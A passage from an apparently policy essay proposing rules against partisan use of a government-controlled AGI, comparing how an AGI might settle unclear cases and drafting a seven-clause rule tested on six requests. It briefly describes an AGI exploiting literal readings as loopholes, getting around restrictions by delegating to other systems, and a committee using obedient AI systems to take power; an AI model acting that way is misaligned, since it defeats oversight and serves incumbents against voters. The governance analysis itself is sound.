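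Campaigns may also ignore the rules. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story, reports that 39 congressional candidates had paid for OpenAI subscriptions and that campaigns were using AI to court voters despite the AI companies' limits. A subscription alone doesn't show that a campaign broke the rules, since OpenAI allows much campaign work.

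The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 instead mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model that understands why partisan use is wrong may better handle a request that nobody foresaw. But an auditor can check a log for seat forecasts much more easily than for good judgment. A state-controlled AGI probably needs both short, firm rules for the clearest cases and reasons to guide it in the rest.

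Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so it might not govern a model built specially for a government. Companies may also find it hard to impose limits on a state. According to Forethought, a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War drew Congress's attention to this issue for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but not for partisan use.

### Why neutral answers do not prevent partisan use

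The executive order that requires the US government's AI systems to be ideologically neutral does not address whom those systems serve. Suppose an auditor asks a system for a campaign plan for the governing party and another for the opposition. The plans are equally good, so the system passes a test of neutrality. Outside the audit, only the governing party can use the system, so only that party gets a plan. Neutrality may even make the plan more useful, because a system biased towards the government might tell the president that a losing strategy was working.

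*SpecEval* offers some evidence that a developer could make a model better at presenting varied political opinions without making it better at avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better on rules about presenting such opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse on the rule against political manipulation.

A strict neutrality rule could also stop a ministry from defending its own policies, which it is allowed to do. A prohibition on partisan use therefore has to be a separate rule.

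### Three ways to settle unclear cases

Any such rule will leave some cases unclear. The US housing department's shutdown banner, for example, blamed the "Radical Left", which an official called an ideology, not a party. If an official asked an AGI to write that banner, the AGI would have to decide whether the rule applied. Forethought considers three ways of deciding and finds a danger in each.

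The AGI could follow the intent of the people who wrote the rule. Forethought objects that this gives the drafters far too much power, because they may have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. For example, if the president's office had drafted the rule, the office could claim it never meant to protect ideologies from criticism. Published notes and examples would reduce the danger, since the AGI could then rely on intentions that everyone had been able to read.

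The AGI could instead predict how an appointed committee would rule. People rely on courts in a similar way, but they stop obeying a court if its judgments become unreasonable enough. Widely used AI systems that always deferred to a committee would remove that limit, and the committee could use them to take power. Forethought suggests having the AGI predict what the members would decide if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but admits that this standard is less well defined. The standard would also be hard to audit, because the AGI could set aside a real ruling on the grounds that a reasonable committee would have ruled differently.

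The third possibility is for the AGI to judge for itself what the text can reasonably mean. Forethought worries that this would leave loopholes. A system that read "party" literally might allow the banner because the banner names no party. Developers could train the system to reject such readings, but those judgments soon become difficult, and if the system judged wrongly, millions of copies would make the same mistake.

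Forethought does not choose among the three. It most firmly recommends a very large effort to find unusual cases in advance and test both the models and the rules on them. Easy cases are of little use for this. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's new specification because many of its added examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. The shutdown banner is a better example than a president asking for an attack advertisement, which would have the same weakness.

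For partisan use, a committee with narrow powers seems the best of the three. The danger Forethought describes comes from a committee that AI systems obey on everything. Someone who seized a committee that can only allow or stop doubtful requests, and cannot give the AGI orders, would gain much less power. The committee also should not be able to permit anything the text clearly forbids. The AGI would apply the text and the committee's published rulings, and would use its own reading only until the committee had ruled. The committee could still do damage by blocking too much or favouring one side, so a court should be able to review its decisions.

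### A draft definition

The draft below combines the concepts defined in the earlier sections, and no government or company has adopted it. Lawyers would have to adapt it to a particular constitution.

> 1\. This rule covers everything the state's system does, for any official, at any hour and whoever pays.

The first clause treats the AGI like a civil servant who is always on duty, without the Hatch Act's exception for senior officials.

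> 2\. A use is partisan if the request, the official's role or related requests show an aim to help or harm a party, candidate or faction, or to keep the incumbent in power. Popularity that comes from doing the state's work does not make a use partisan. The system judges each part of a request separately.

This is a purpose test. The words about the incumbent come from Forethought's concern with officials who consolidate their power. The second sentence protects work such as shortening hospital waiting times. The last sentence lets the AGI remove a partisan sentence from a useful message and send the rest. It also stops an official from hiding a small partisan task inside a large legitimate one.

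> 3\. The system must refuse the acts listed here, and no official may authorise them. It must not pass them to another system.

| Forbidden act | Notion it rests on |
|---|---|
| Campaigning, openly or by implication, for or against a party or candidate, or for a measure that would extend the incumbent's term or powers | Partisan activity and public information |
| Hiding that a message comes from the government, or concealing a chatbot's instructions from its users | Propaganda |
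| Deceiving people or exploiting their fears to change their views | Persuasion |
| Starting conversations to win support for a measure that the parties contest, or selecting messages about it for their effect on opinion | Persuasion |
| Choosing recipients, delivery times or targets of eligibility checks by predicted vote or a proxy for it | Voter targeting |
| Gathering information on a politician beyond what a recorded official task requires | Opposition research |
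| Forecasting votes or seats, sorting opinion by how close a district is, or advising on how to win votes | Political advice |

OpenAI's root-level rules are a working model for the ban on authorisation, because its customers cannot override them. The ban on passing work to another system also has a precedent in OpenAI's new specification, which, according to Mowshowitz, prohibits its models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

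> 4\. The system may do the following only with multi-party approval: criticise a named party on constitutional grounds; open confidential records in a search that names a politician; use personal data from a public service for a new purpose; or campaign on a ballot measure that clause 3 does not cover, if a law clearly authorises it.

These acts can be legitimate, but an incumbent could easily abuse them. The first comes from the German rulings on neutrality, the second from the discussion of opposition research, the third from voter targeting and the fourth from the Californian rule on public information. The approvers might be an auditor, a member of the election commission and a retired judge, none of whom owes their job to the current government. For confidential records, a serving judge or an independent prosecutor should also have to consent. The list is short because human approvers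 can carefully read dozens of requests a day, but not thousands.

> 5\. The system may freely tell people about their rights and duties, answer their questions accurately, and explain the government's policies and the reasons for them to anyone who asks. It may draft official statements defending those policies. It may tell officials what the public thinks of a policy and whom the policy would hurt.

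A list of permitted acts keeps the AGI from refusing ordinary work just because the work has a political side. The list relies on the definition of public information and on the distinction between political and electoral advice. When the AGI explains a measure that the parties dispute, it should also present a reply written by the opposition. If the list conflicts with clause 3, clause 3 takes priority, so the AGI still may not give even an accurate answer about opinion in marginal districts.

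> 6\. The system must hold any unsolicited mass message that would be delivered in the six months before an election, unless a law fixes the message's date or waiting would harm the recipients.

Outside the pre-election period, the AGI sends a routine message even if it is doubtful, and leaves it for later review. Near an election, the AGI holds such a message unless the ministry shows why it cannot wait. Timing is one factor in the context test, but this clause makes it decisive. The period roughly matches the German one, and counting the date of delivery follows the Indian election commission's order. The clause works badly where a prime minister can call an election at a few weeks' notice, because only the government would know that the period was coming. In such a country, the period could start with the announcement, and reviewers could look back at messages from the preceding months.

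> 7\. If the system cannot tell whether a use is partisan, it must ask the official what it is for and record the answer. It may then do whatever would be acceptable even if the answer were false. It must hold any irreversible action until the approvers decide. An independent auditor must be able to read the full log.

The last clause is based on the arithmetic of false alarms and OpenAI's example of the user who may be lying. It needs a time limit, or the approvers could block a policy by not responding. Ontario treats silence as approval, which is reasonable for most of the year, but in the six months before an election silence should count as refusal.

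The draft leaves at least two terms open to interpretation, "contest" and "faction". The approvers would have to interpret "contest" for each measure. "Faction" matters when a president uses the system against a rival in his own party, a case that an AGI would often miss.

### The six requests under the draft

| Request | Outcome | Main clause |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Letter on the child benefit eight weeks before an election | Send one approved text if a law fixes the date or waiting would harm families; otherwise hold it until after the vote | 6 |
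| (B) Official chatbot on the government's record | Allow, with published instructions | 5 |
| (C) Persuading doubtful citizens to support a tax reform | Refuse, unless the reform is settled law and the aim is to get people to comply | 3 |
| (D) Registration reminder, choosing whom to contact first | Remind every unregistered adult on a date fixed by law; refuse to rank people by predicted vote | 3 and 6 |
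| (E) File on the senator blocking a treaty | Give the negotiator material on the treaty only | 3 |
| (F) Forecast of which budget is more popular in marginal districts | Refuse, and offer national figures | 3 |

The draft handles request (A) badly. Suppose the governing party uses its majority to pass a law under which the benefit starts eight weeks before the election. Because a law fixes the date, the AGI sends the letter. The letter contains nothing partisan, but it tells every family with children about a new payment shortly before voting. The electoral advantage comes from the date, which parliament chose before anyone sent the AGI a request.

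The exception for harm creates a similar problem. Suppose the benefit began in the spring, and the ministry finds that 200,000 families have not claimed their €100 a month, which it cannot pay retrospectively. If the AGI delayed a reminder until after the vote, eight weeks away, these families would together lose about €40 million. The draft rightly allows the reminder. But people lose money whenever they fail to claim a benefit, so a ministry could save its reminders for the weeks before an election and justify them under the exception every time.

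Removing the exception would punish the families for the ministry's timing. It would be better to check when the ministry could have written. If the log shows that the AGI identified the families in April and nobody asked for a letter until September, an auditor can ask the ministry to explain the delay. That would not stop the letter, but the auditor could expose the ministry before the vote by publishing the dates at once. Parliament could also require new benefits to start on the same day every year. Neither the AGI nor its approvers could impose that rule, because it would bind the legislature.
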